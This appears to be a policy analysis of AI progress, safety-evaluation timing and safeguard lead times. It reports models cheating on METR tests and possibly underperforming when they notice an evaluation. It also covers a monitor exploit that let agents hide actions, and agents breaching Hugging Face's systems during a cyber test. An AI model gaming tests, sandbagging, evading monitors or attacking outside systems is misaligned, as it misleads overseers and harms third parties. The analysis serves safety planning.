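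Some delay is unavoidable, because a change of pace shows up only after progress has accumulated. The warning sign in Davidson's Forethought note, three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, makes it possible to calculate how much. Suppose the pace jumps from 1 to *m* and stays there. After *x* months at the new pace, the last 18 months contain *mx* + (18 − *x*) months' worth of ordinary progress. Setting this equal to 36 gives

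*x* = 18/(*m* − 1).

With Davidson's shorter window, in which a year's worth of progress takes six months, the delay falls to 6/(*m* − 1). The table shows both delays and, in brackets, the ordinary progress the company would make during each.

| New pace | Delay with the 18-month window | Delay with the 6-month window |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 months (36 months' worth) | 6 months (12 months' worth) |
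| 3 | 9 months (27 months' worth) | 3 months (9 months' worth) |
| 5 | 4.5 months (22.5 months' worth) | 1.5 months (7.5 months' worth) |

With the shorter window, more than six months' worth of progress always happens before the company reacts, however sharp the jump. If software were the only source of progress, a danger threshold that had been six months away would be crossed before the alarm went off.

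Davidson's test of ability is meant to fill this gap. A company would choose, for example, ten AI research tasks and argue that a model unable to do five of them by itself could not speed up research much. The test only has to rule out a large speed-up, so the company can start with easy tasks and replace them with harder ones as models improve. If a model passed the final version, the company would pause. It could then give a few employees access and run a randomised trial of how much the model helped them. If it decided to go ahead, it would reconsider that decision every month for six months.

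A faster trend at one company can also have a harmless explanation. thezvi notes that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index and that the two companies' latest models are now almost level. Some of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore come from catching up, which would bring thresholds closer for Anthropic but not for the industry's leading models.

Explanations for the companies' recent speed also differ. METR credits AI with about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. The Russian-language article *OpenAI предложила общий показатель для измерения прогресса ИИ* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks recent acceleration comes mostly from long-term investment in research and computing power, with some contribution from the latest models. Acceleration from either cause would bring danger thresholds closer.

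### Can companies trust the tests?

thezvi lists five tests that OpenAI used to assess GPT-6.2 Astra's AI research ability. The model had to find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, write small programs that run a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip, cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve a trained model within a fixed budget, and build models for machine-learning competitions. These are realistic research engineering tasks, but OpenAI sets the goal in each one, so a model could do well without being able to tell which questions are worth studying.

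thezvi calls Astra's result on training a small language model "a huge jump". Sudden jumps make a test a poor alarm, because a model can go from a low score to a very high one within a generation without ever passing through the range that would have served as a warning. He considers the five tests good enough only in combination with experience of using the model inside the company.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an essay on METR's time horizon, points out that models learn to ace most benchmarks soon after they appear, and that scores on the harder replacements aren't comparable with the old ones. Time horizons avoid this problem by using one scale for tasks that take a person anywhere from seconds to a full working day.

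Cheating has since undermined that scale. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that when METR tested Sol in June 2026, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated. Counting those attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The first two figures differ by a factor of about 24, or 4.6 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of how to count cheating changes the estimate by about a year and a half of progress. METR considered none of the figures robust but still concluded that Sol was below Critical for AI self-improvement, so that conclusion must have rested largely on other evidence and expert judgement.

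Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

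A model that recognises a test might hold back, and GPT-6.2 Astra's odd biology results suggest it may have done so. It scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests for the High threshold and only a little higher on those for Critical. Among outside evaluators, SecureBio found both gains and losses, while Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi's best guess is that the model noticed some of the tests and tried less hard, deliberately or not. However, the evaluators also used different tests, which could explain much of the disagreement.

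Models holding back on tests would be especially damaging for an early-warning system. A second test helps only if it fails for different reasons from the first. A model that underperforms whenever it recognises a test of something dangerous may do so in both AI research and biology, and then neither test would give a warning.

Records of real work avoid this problem, since a model is less likely to treat an ordinary request as a test, but they have other biases. OpenAI reports that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Such a change could have a large effect. If agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, increasing the share of easy tasks from a quarter to three quarters raises overall success from 22.5% to 47.5%, even if the agents don't improve.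 Changes in delegation could also make agents' improvement look smaller than it is, because people tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust an agent.

The LessWrong critique of OpenAI's Critical level argues that both the leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, and the lagging one, a fivefold speed-up, trigger too late. By the time a model outperforms the best human researchers, there may be little time left to respond. The superhuman agent is a leading indicator only of the fivefold speed-up, and recent events support the objection, since Astra reached Critical in cyber before OpenAI had declared either indicator met.

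The critique also objected that OpenAI judged its own models on self-improvement, while outside organisations tested them in biology and cyber. METR's outside assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol a month later partly addressed this objection. However, OpenAI still makes the final decision, so outside assessors can expose a conclusion that suits the company but can't stop the company from reaching it.

### Skills that must come first

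Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, proposes a reporting system in *Precursory Capabilities* (2025). It defines precursory capabilities as the smaller skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous, and would arrange them in zones that run from basic skills up to the dangerous capability itself. Developers would report each precursory capability to government AI institutes as soon as they found it, before releasing the model, and the institutes would alert each other.

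Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, proposes that companies use these skills as triggers instead of their current thresholds, which he considers too vague. For example, readers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI's first framework meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon. He wants standards bodies to write one list for the whole industry so that outsiders could compare companies.

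Models reached their current biology and cyber levels without reaching OpenAI's High level of AI research ability, so that ability was apparently not a precursor in this sense for those levels. The ability to judge whether a biological plan is new and feasible seems a much better candidate for the novel-weapons threshold. A company that wants warning of that threshold would probably learn more from testing this skill than from testing AI research ability.

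Testing for a precursor, a skill that a dangerous ability requires, is more useful for ruling out that ability than for detecting it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has the dangerous ability, and that half of harmless models also have the precursor. Finding the precursor raises the chance of danger only to 33%, while not finding it lowers the chance to zero. But if one in five models with the precursor hides it by underperforming on the test, a negative result no longer rules out the ability and leaves a chance of about 8%.

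The warning can also come long before the danger, and how long is hard to predict. In AISI's self-replication tests, models did well on many component tasks but were still unlikely to copy themselves in real conditions. If an institute raised an alarm each time models mastered a component, people could stop heeding its warnings before the danger arrived.

### Perplexity as a general alarm

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and base common limits partly on it, as Reuters reported. He thinks AI could help to make fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027. Perplexity is based on how well a model predicts each token in a text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

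log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

Lower log-perplexity is better. A log-perplexity of 0.8 corresponds to a perplexity of e^0.8, or about 2.2, which means the model's uncertainty is on average equivalent to a choice between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, and new abilities in mathematics and cyber appeared as it fell, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and Pachocki writes that groundbreaking results began with a model at about 0.76. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. A company that used perplexity as an alarm would therefore know to expect something new,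 but not whether to prepare for a biological danger or a cyber one.

OpenAI's past results give mixed support for using perplexity as an early warning. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology during that period, so perplexity would have given no warning of it. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3, the first generation that OpenAI treated as High in cyber, so in that case perplexity changed at about the same time as the danger.

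Perplexity missed the first crossing because OpenAI measures it on the base model, before the training that teaches a model to reason step by step. Pachocki lists this among the limits of his proposal, which Mint's *Explained* quotes. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but leaves its perplexity unchanged. A model could therefore cross a danger threshold that depends mainly on better reasoning or better tools without any change in its perplexity.

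Using the base model has advantages too. It has not yet learned to act as an assistant, so it is probably less able to recognise a test and hold back. The company can also measure it before the finished model exists. The score reflects progress whether it came from automated research, more staff or more chips, so an alarm based on perplexity would cover a case that Anthropic's AI research threshold deliberately leaves out.

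Models from different companies are harder to compare because developers train on different data, test on different text and divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict the same passage with the same total error of 4, the one that divides it into five tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.8, while the one that divides it into four has 1.0. Measuring error per byte of text would remove this effect of tokenization. Microsoft instead used OpenAI's test text and tokenizer, and its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

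Even on a single scale, an association between perplexity and ability may mean less than it seems to. thezvi doubts that lower perplexity explains the leap in mathematics, since almost everything about these models improves over time. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on.

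Nobody knows how low the score can go, either. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some log-perplexity. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error if that minimum is 0.6, but only a quarter if it is 0.4. Pachocki expects that as models approach the minimum, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability, so an alarm set at regular steps in perplexity would give less and less warning.

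## How often must models be evaluated if progress speeds up?

When AI progress speeds up, companies have to increase how often they evaluate their models by a larger factor than the speed-up itself, because testing a model and acting on the result still take just as long.

### The longest safe interval

Suppose an evaluation finds a model just below the level that would set off an alarm. Let *B* be the safety buffer between the alarm and the danger threshold, measured in months of baseline progress, and let *m* be the pace of progress relative to the baseline. The company's models will then reach the threshold in *B*/*m* months. Before that happens, the company has to start another evaluation, finish it and put its response in place. If finishing and responding take *e* months, the longest safe interval between the start of one evaluation and the start of the next is

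*I* = *B*/*m* − *e*.

The table uses a buffer of six months and allows one month to evaluate and respond.

| Pace (*m*) | Months until the buffer runs out | Longest safe interval, in months | Evaluations per year | Buffer needed to keep a five-month interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 2.4 | 6 months |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 12 months |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 24 | 24 months |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | No schedule works | 36 months |

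If progress is twice as fast, the company needs 2.5 times as many evaluations, and if it is four times as fast, the company needs ten times as many. If progress is more than three times as fast, the company has to start each evaluation before finishing the previous one.

The pace here includes progress from every source, not only automated research. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a buffer that would last six months at the old pace would require an evaluation every two months. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, which would require an evaluation every 3.6 months at the low end and every month at the high end.

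A company that has not noticed the speed-up will test too rarely. If it still tests every five months when progress is twice as fast, its models can cross the threshold three months after an evaluation. The next evaluation starts two months later, and the response takes another month. By then the models have been over the threshold for three months and have moved beyond it by what would ordinarily be six months of progress. A company could easily miss the speed-up, since METR published its estimate more than a year after Anthropic's pace began to rise.

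Besides testing more often, a company can widen the buffer, but then much weaker models set off the alarm. At four times the baseline pace, keeping the five-month interval between evaluations would mean raising the alarm two years' worth of baseline progress before the threshold, and nobody can measure that distance well. The company can also evaluate and respond faster. Cutting the time this takes from a month to two weeks, still at four times the baseline pace, doubles the safe interval from half a month to a month.

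Alternatively, the company can stop development during each evaluation. Its models then make no progress while it tests them, so *e* drops out of the formula and the interval becomes *B*/*m*. At a pace of four, the company would develop for a month and a half, stop for a month, then repeat, so development would be paused 40% of the time.

The formula also assumes that capabilities improve smoothly, but they jump with each new model. A jump as large as Mythos Preview's, which equaled about six months of earlier progress, would use up a six-month buffer between one model and the next, however often the company tested its finished models. To detect such a jump in time, the company would have to test the new model partway through training.

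### What companies have promised

In its first framework, from 2024, Google aimed to evaluate its models every time effective compute rose sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that follows a model's main training run. It also planned to set alarms that a model would trigger while still at least that far from a threshold. Because this minimum buffer was the same size as the interval between evaluations, a model that fell just short of triggering the alarm in one round could reach the threshold as the next round began, leaving no time to evaluate and respond. Google partly covered this gap by saying that it would pause development or deployment, or add other precautions, if its safeguards were not ready.

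If evaluations are due after a set rise in effective compute, they come sooner when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a sixfold rise takes about 9.8 months, or 4.9 months at twice the pace. The fine-tuning rule does not adjust if it refers to calendar months. The same 2024 framework gave tripled algorithmic progress as an example of its first AI research threshold. If fine-tuning also sped up threefold, three calendar months would bring as much improvement as nine months at the earlier pace.

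Anthropic's first policy called for assessments every three months and a sixfold buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, required a full assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it could not measure those improvements directly. It wanted to finish testing and decide within about a month.

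The abandoned sixfold buffer would have helped here. With evaluations at every fourfold increase, it would have left a further 1.5-fold increase for evaluating and responding. That would take about 2.2 months at the baseline pace in Anthropic's example and 1.1 months at twice that pace, just enough for the month that Anthropic allowed for testing. Instead of using a fixed buffer, Anthropic's evaluators made informal forecasts of how much results would improve before the next round. If a model was only just below a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

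The current version sets deadlines for publishing risk analyses but no longer fixes how often Anthropic must test. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Just before a new report appears, the last one can be about seven months out of date. If progress doubled in speed, those seven months would contain 14 months of progress at the old pace. Anthropic also publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. In 2026 it has released models much more often than every six months, so testing at each release has partly made up for the time between reports. That would stop working if Anthropic kept improving its models but held back releases.

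Google has also dropped its fixed intervals. It says it may test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if progress becomes too fast for the buffer. The formula supports this response, but Google has not committed to it or said what pace would count as too fast. When a model sets off an alert, Google can also decide that the model is still far from danger and reset the alert threshold. That can be sensible if the old threshold was badly placed, but a company under pressure could use the same freedom to shrink its buffer.

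Nine of the 12 published policies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) set out when or how often the company would evaluate its models, but those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) mostly ties disclosure to releases. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The developer decides what counts as a substantial modification, but its framework must explain how it decides. The developer must also review that framework at least once a year.

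A separate rule covers models used inside the company. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses. The rule sets a schedule for reporting assessments but not for carrying them out, so a company could comply and still test too rarely for its buffer.

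The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to regulating the tests themselves. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Code calls for lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points, a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and monitoring afterwards. CSET adds that companies should release a model only if all its systemic risks are acceptable by criteria they set in advance. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, or order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

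BCLP, another law firm, reads the Code as requiring a risk assessment at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is doubt about a company's framework or whether the company is following it. A year is much too long as the only limit, because at twice the baseline pace, two years' worth of progress would happen in that time. The Code's value during a speed-up therefore depends on the trigger points each company picks. METR's template for complying with the Code also includes the company's estimate of when it may reach higher risk tiers. A company that updates those dates as the pace changes could use them to schedule its next evaluation.

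### Which triggers catch which gains

Evaluations can be triggered by the passage of time, the amount of computation used in training, or a model's measured ability. The choice of trigger matters more when research is automated, because automation mainly speeds up software progress, which some triggers cannot detect.

Raw training compute is the worst trigger for a new evaluation because it doesn't reflect faster progress in algorithms. If a company's training compute triples each year, a fourfold rise takes about 15 months. If automated research then makes algorithms improve three times as fast, the overall pace doubles in Anthropic's example. The fourfold rise still takes 15 months, but 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace now happens in that time.

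An evaluation rule based on effective compute does adjust when progress speeds up. In the same example, a fourfold rise takes 7.6 months at the baseline pace and 3.8 months at twice that pace. But the rule requires measuring effective compute, which Anthropic planned to do by tracking performance on relevant material during a model's main training. It called the method an open research question. It left gains from later training, better prompts and better tools to the six-month calendar rule. If those gains arrive twice as fast, each six-month interval will include a year's worth at the baseline pace.

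| Source of improvement | Calendar trigger | Raw compute trigger | Effective compute trigger | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More training compute | Fires on schedule, even if that is too late | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Better training algorithms | Same | Misses it | Fires if someone measures the gain | Fires |
| Fine-tuning and other later training | Same | Mostly misses it | May miss it | Fires if the test covers the skill |
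| Better tools or more computation per task | Same | Misses it | Misses it | Fires only if someone repeats the test with them |

A company using a capability trigger runs a quick test regularly and starts a full evaluation when the score passes a set level. METR's template for companies behind the frontier is similar. The company checks that its best models stay below a set level of general ability, and stricter measures take effect once one of them passes it. METR sets the level low because simple benchmarks only roughly indicate dangerous ability. Companies using the template also forecast how much training compute their models would need to pass the level. With faster algorithmic progress, a model could pass it using less compute than forecast.

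Improvements that require no training are the hardest to catch. A model's results can improve when a user gives it better tools or lets it work for longer, as AISI found when it removed the limit on how much text models could process in its cyber tests. The developer may not have done any new training, in which case neither compute trigger is met. Google tries to allow for this by testing models with the tools and computation that people are likely to use later. Anthropic's 2025 policy also left some margin for methods that a moderately resourced group could apply in the months after testing. Both allowances have to grow if those methods improve faster.

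A company could reasonably combine several triggers and evaluate its models as soon as any one of them is met. Triggers based on effective compute or a capability test would bring evaluations forward when progress sped up, and a calendar deadline would limit the damage if those measurements missed something. Anthropic's 2025 policy had this structure. Its weakness was that the six-month interval was fixed, when the company could have recalculated it whenever its estimate of the pace of progress changed.

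### Models in use before release

Testing a model just before public release protects against misuse by customers, but it comes too late for some other dangers. A thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist, and the model can sabotage research or speed up work on its successor as soon as staff start using it.

If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and progress runs at twice the baseline pace, the company makes six months' worth of baseline progress before the release. If the released model was just below the alarm, its successor could already be at the danger threshold while evaluators are still writing up the older model. The unreleased models that METR examined at Anthropic show that such a gap is realistic.

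Google requires its full assessment only before a new model's first external deployment, and may skip it for low-risk releases to a small group of trusted testers. It also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use of a model that reaches one of its AI research thresholds, and says it manages risk throughout development, on various versions of a model. But the safeguards depend on finding out whether an internal model has reached a threshold, and Google sets no deadline for doing so.

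Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The rule does not limit how long Anthropic can take to make that determination. It also covers only risks from misaligned models and automated research, so an internal model would not trigger it by becoming much better at helping people make biological weapons. This exclusion makes some sense if only vetted staff can use the model, but it ignores the possibility that someone steals it.

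### When tests miss what models can do

The interval formula assumes that evaluators measure a model correctly. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, consider what happens when they do not. They place danger on a single scale and give the tests a detection rate *r*(*y*) at each level *y*. A test for a level that the model has not reached always comes back negative, so evaluators can underestimate the danger but never overestimate it. Their estimate is the highest level at which any test succeeds. If the true level is *Y*, the probability that the estimate is no higher than *x* is

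exp(−∫ₓ^*Y* *r*(*u*) d*u*),

which is the chance that every test between *x* and *Y* misses. If the detection rate is a constant *k*, the estimate soon settles at an average of 1/*k* below the truth.

In the first simulation, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and models climb one level per time step. Bova and colleagues compare a strong set of tests with a weak set that has a quarter of its detection rate. On average, the strong set detects the crossing half a step late and the weak set about 1.5 steps late. The weak set also misses it nearly 10% of the time. When the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators couldn't fund harder tests, the chance of a miss rises to about 10% for the strong set and 40% for the weak one. If the threshold is above the level where the detection rate drops, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

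If evaluators spend the whole budget on the harder tests, so that testing is weak below level 6 and strong above it, they notice the crossing about one step later than in the first simulation. They also have little idea how dangerous models are as models approach the threshold, so they may not prepare. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers.

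If faster progress took models through twice as many levels in a year and evaluators kept building tests at the same speed, each level would get half as much testing. That would halve the detection rate, and the chance of a miss would become its square root, rising from just under 10% to about 30%.

Competition could also erode testing while results still look good. In another simulation, companies invest heavily in tests at first and then cut back under market pressure. The early tests stay accurate until models outgrow them, and then the estimates suddenly fall far below the true danger. Bova and colleagues also warn that people facing a tight deadline may dismiss the first signs of danger as false alarms, in which case even prompt detection would not help. They suggest that governments consider requiring developers to scale up in smaller steps if dangerous models could arrive before the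 tests are ready. Smaller steps would also make it less likely that a single new model uses up the whole buffer.

The model is theoretical. It has only one scale of danger and no false alarms, and Bova and colleagues found it hard to work out detection rates from real evaluations. Its percentages are therefore illustrations. But it does show that an evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do, and this changes the interval formula. If tests underestimate a model by *u* months of baseline progress, a model that seems to be at the edge of the buffer has already used up *u* months of it. The longest safe interval becomes

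*I* = (*B* − *u*)/*m* − *e*.

With the six-month buffer and one-month evaluation used above, underestimating capabilities by two months of progress at the baseline pace cuts the interval between evaluations from two months to one if progress is twice as fast. If progress is four times as fast, the interval falls to zero.

### The costs of testing more often

Faster progress calls for more frequent testing, but Anthropic's experience suggests that this can make the tests worse. Anthropic lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six because it found that the shorter schedule forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

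Under the extended formula, rushing an evaluation can mean that the next one has to start sooner. With a six-month buffer and progress at twice the baseline pace, a careful evaluation that takes one month and underestimates the model by one month of baseline progress allows an interval of 1.5 months. A rushed evaluation that takes two weeks but underestimates the model by three months of baseline progress allows only one month.

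Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* quotes wording, apparently from a draft of the EU Code, that suggested evaluating models at every two- to fourfold rise in effective compute. It objects that drawing out what a model can do now takes substantial computation and time. At the growth rate in Anthropic's example, these evaluations would come due every 3.8 to 7.6 months, and twice as often if the pace of growth doubled.

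Some of the most informative tests cannot be hurried. Participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had eight weeks to work, not counting the time needed to analyse the results. With a six-month buffer, a trial of that length would use up all the available time once progress reached a little over three times the baseline pace. Companies could still run such trials occasionally to check whether their quicker tests are accurate. Outside review takes time too. Anthropic asks external reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days. If a company waited for a review of that length before acting, *e* would rise from one month to two, and the longest safe interval between evaluations would fall to zero at three times the baseline pace instead of six.

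The workload also rises quickly. If each evaluation takes a team one month, the schedule in the first table requires 2.4 team-months a year at the baseline pace, 6 at twice the pace and 24 at four times the pace. Twenty-four team-months would occupy two teams all year, leaving them no time to recover or build the next set of tests, and biology, cyber and autonomy may each need their own teams.

Lighter automated checks can replace much of this work. When Google updates a model it has already assessed, it looks at features such as size and general benchmark scores, and may run automated versions of its danger tests to confirm that the model is still below a threshold. Anthropic used a similar check in 2025 to decide which models needed full testing. These checks save labour, but they do not make the full evaluation faster. If a light check takes three days and a flagged model then needs a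 month of testing and response, *e* is about 1.1 months, slightly more than before.

The company gains time only if it halts further training and restricts the model as soon as the light check raises an alarm, and waits for the full results before resuming. Then *e* falls to about three days. At four times the baseline pace, the longest safe interval rises from half a month to 1.4 months, which means about nine checks a year. If one check in ten gave a false alarm, the company would lose slightly less than a month a year to needless halts, compared with 40% of its time if it stopped for every full evaluation. The light check would have to be very good at catching dangerous models, because a model that passed it would get no further testing.

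## Is there enough time to prepare the next level of safeguards?

There probably isn't enough time to prepare the most demanding safeguards unless companies start building them long before any model needs them. A company can respond to an alarm within a month if it only has to switch on protections it already has. New protections can take years to build, and a model's improvement at AI research doesn't speed up the construction of a secure data centre.

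### How the margin disappears

Suppose two danger thresholds are *G* months apart at the baseline rate, and a company starts building safeguards for the higher one when its models reach the lower one. Let *S* be the safeguard lead time, the number of months from deciding to build a safeguard to having it work. With a multiplier of *m*, the time to spare is

*G*/*m* − *S*.

If the thresholds are 24 months apart at the baseline rate of progress and the safeguards take 18 months to prepare, the company finishes six months early. With a multiplier of 2, its models reach the higher threshold after 12 months, and the safeguards are six months late. During those six months, the models make another year's worth of baseline progress. The safeguards are ready just in time at a multiplier of 24/18, or about 1.3, which is below the 1.7 derived above for Anthropic.

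To be ready on time with a multiplier of 2, the company has to start work on the higher level's safeguards 18 months before its models reach the higher threshold. The 24 months of baseline progress between the two thresholds would take only 12 calendar months, so the work has to begin six months before models reach the lower threshold.

If the multiplier is rising, the company needs an even longer head start. Suppose it starts at 1 and doubles every year. Over the next 18 months, models would make about 2.6 years' worth of progress at the baseline pace ((2^1.5 − 1)/ln 2), or 32 months. If the multiplier starts at 2 instead, they would make 63 months' worth. In both cases, a company that planned around today's pace would start too late.

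Delays can also build up from one level to the next. With a multiplier of 2, a single team that finished each set of safeguards before starting the next would be six months late for the first threshold, 12 months late for the second and 18 months late for the third. Two teams could keep up by working on different levels at the same time, if they started early enough. But one of them would often be designing safeguards for models that nobody had seen yet, and might build the wrong safeguards.

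All of this assumes that AI does not also shorten *S* by helping to build the safeguards.

### How long real safeguards take

Some safeguards against misuse are classifiers, which are separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic relied on them to meet its ASL-3 standard for chemical and biological weapons. It published its first policy in September 2023 and activated the ASL-3 protections 20 months later, in May 2025.

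Those 20 months are only a rough measure of the lead time. Anthropic activated the protections when a model first seemed to need them, so they may have been ready earlier. The company has not said how many people worked on them or for how long. GovAI notes that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, has emphasised how much effort the protections took to build.

Improving existing safeguards is quicker than building new ones. OpenAI has strengthened its protections against cyber misuse with every launch since February 2026, when it first treated a model as High in cyber. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity. For Astra, it also changed the model's training. In tests with prompts designed to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had about seven months between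 its first High model and its first Critical one, and used that time to add to a system that was already running.

Monitoring for harmful actions by the model itself can also expand quickly. By August 2026, OpenAI had a new system in which detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computation. The system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. At that rate, a company with a fixed supply of chips that monitored everything could run about 17% less inference (1 − 1/1.2).

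Monitoring that covers more activity can still have gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found weaknesses including an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

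Securing a model's weights takes the longest. After interviewing more than 30 experts, RAND (2024) set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Google's security recommendations use.

| Level | Attacks that the security can probably stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack indiscriminately | Not specified |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making untargeted or moderate-effort attacks | Not specified |
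| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

RAND judged in 2024 that companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year. These included storing model weights in fewer places, giving fewer people access to them and setting up programmes to detect insider threats. It gave five years as an example of how long defences against the most capable attackers might take.

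RAND also said that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, such as specialised hardware that would let people use a model without being able to copy it. RAND did not estimate how many years SL4 would take, but even that level requires companies to build critical protections into hardware and perhaps to change how they set up data centres.

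The experts disagreed most about the higher security levels. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the first group is right, the longest lead times matter much less.

A year later, people working on SL5 still thought it was years away. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of about 40 people, which she co-leads, that aims to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. She informally estimated that most leading companies were then finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in a first revision in 2026, two years after RAND's report, but much work remains before a working data centre meets it.

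METR's template calls for protection against top-priority operations by state hackers once a model automates AI research. This level of protection closely matches RAND's definition of SL5. The ability most likely to speed up AI progress therefore requires the safeguard that takes longest to build.

Faster research also produces more methods worth stealing, and companies may find these even harder to protect than weights. A leading model's weights are a very large file, so a company has some chance of noticing if someone copies them. But an algorithmic improvement may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends dividing up knowledge so that few people have a complete picture. Protecting this knowledge from the most capable states could mean isolated buildings,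 intensive vetting and limits on remote work and travel, and some of these measures might take years to prepare.

The table compares these lead times. The last column assumes that thresholds are 24 months apart at the baseline rate and that work starts when models reach the lower threshold. A figure below 1 means the safeguard would be late even without a speed-up.

| Safeguard | Calendar time | Baseline progress in that time if the multiplier is 2 | Highest multiplier at which it is ready on time |
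|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's urgent security measures | About 1 year | 2 years | 2 |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | 20 months | 40 months | 1.2 |
| The option of SL5 (the task force's aim) | 3 years | 6 years | 0.7 |
| Defences against the most capable attackers (RAND's example) | 5 years | 10 years | 0.4 |

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

A company whose safeguards are late can also stop and wait for them. OpenAI did this twice in 2026.

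In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because, according to Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest.

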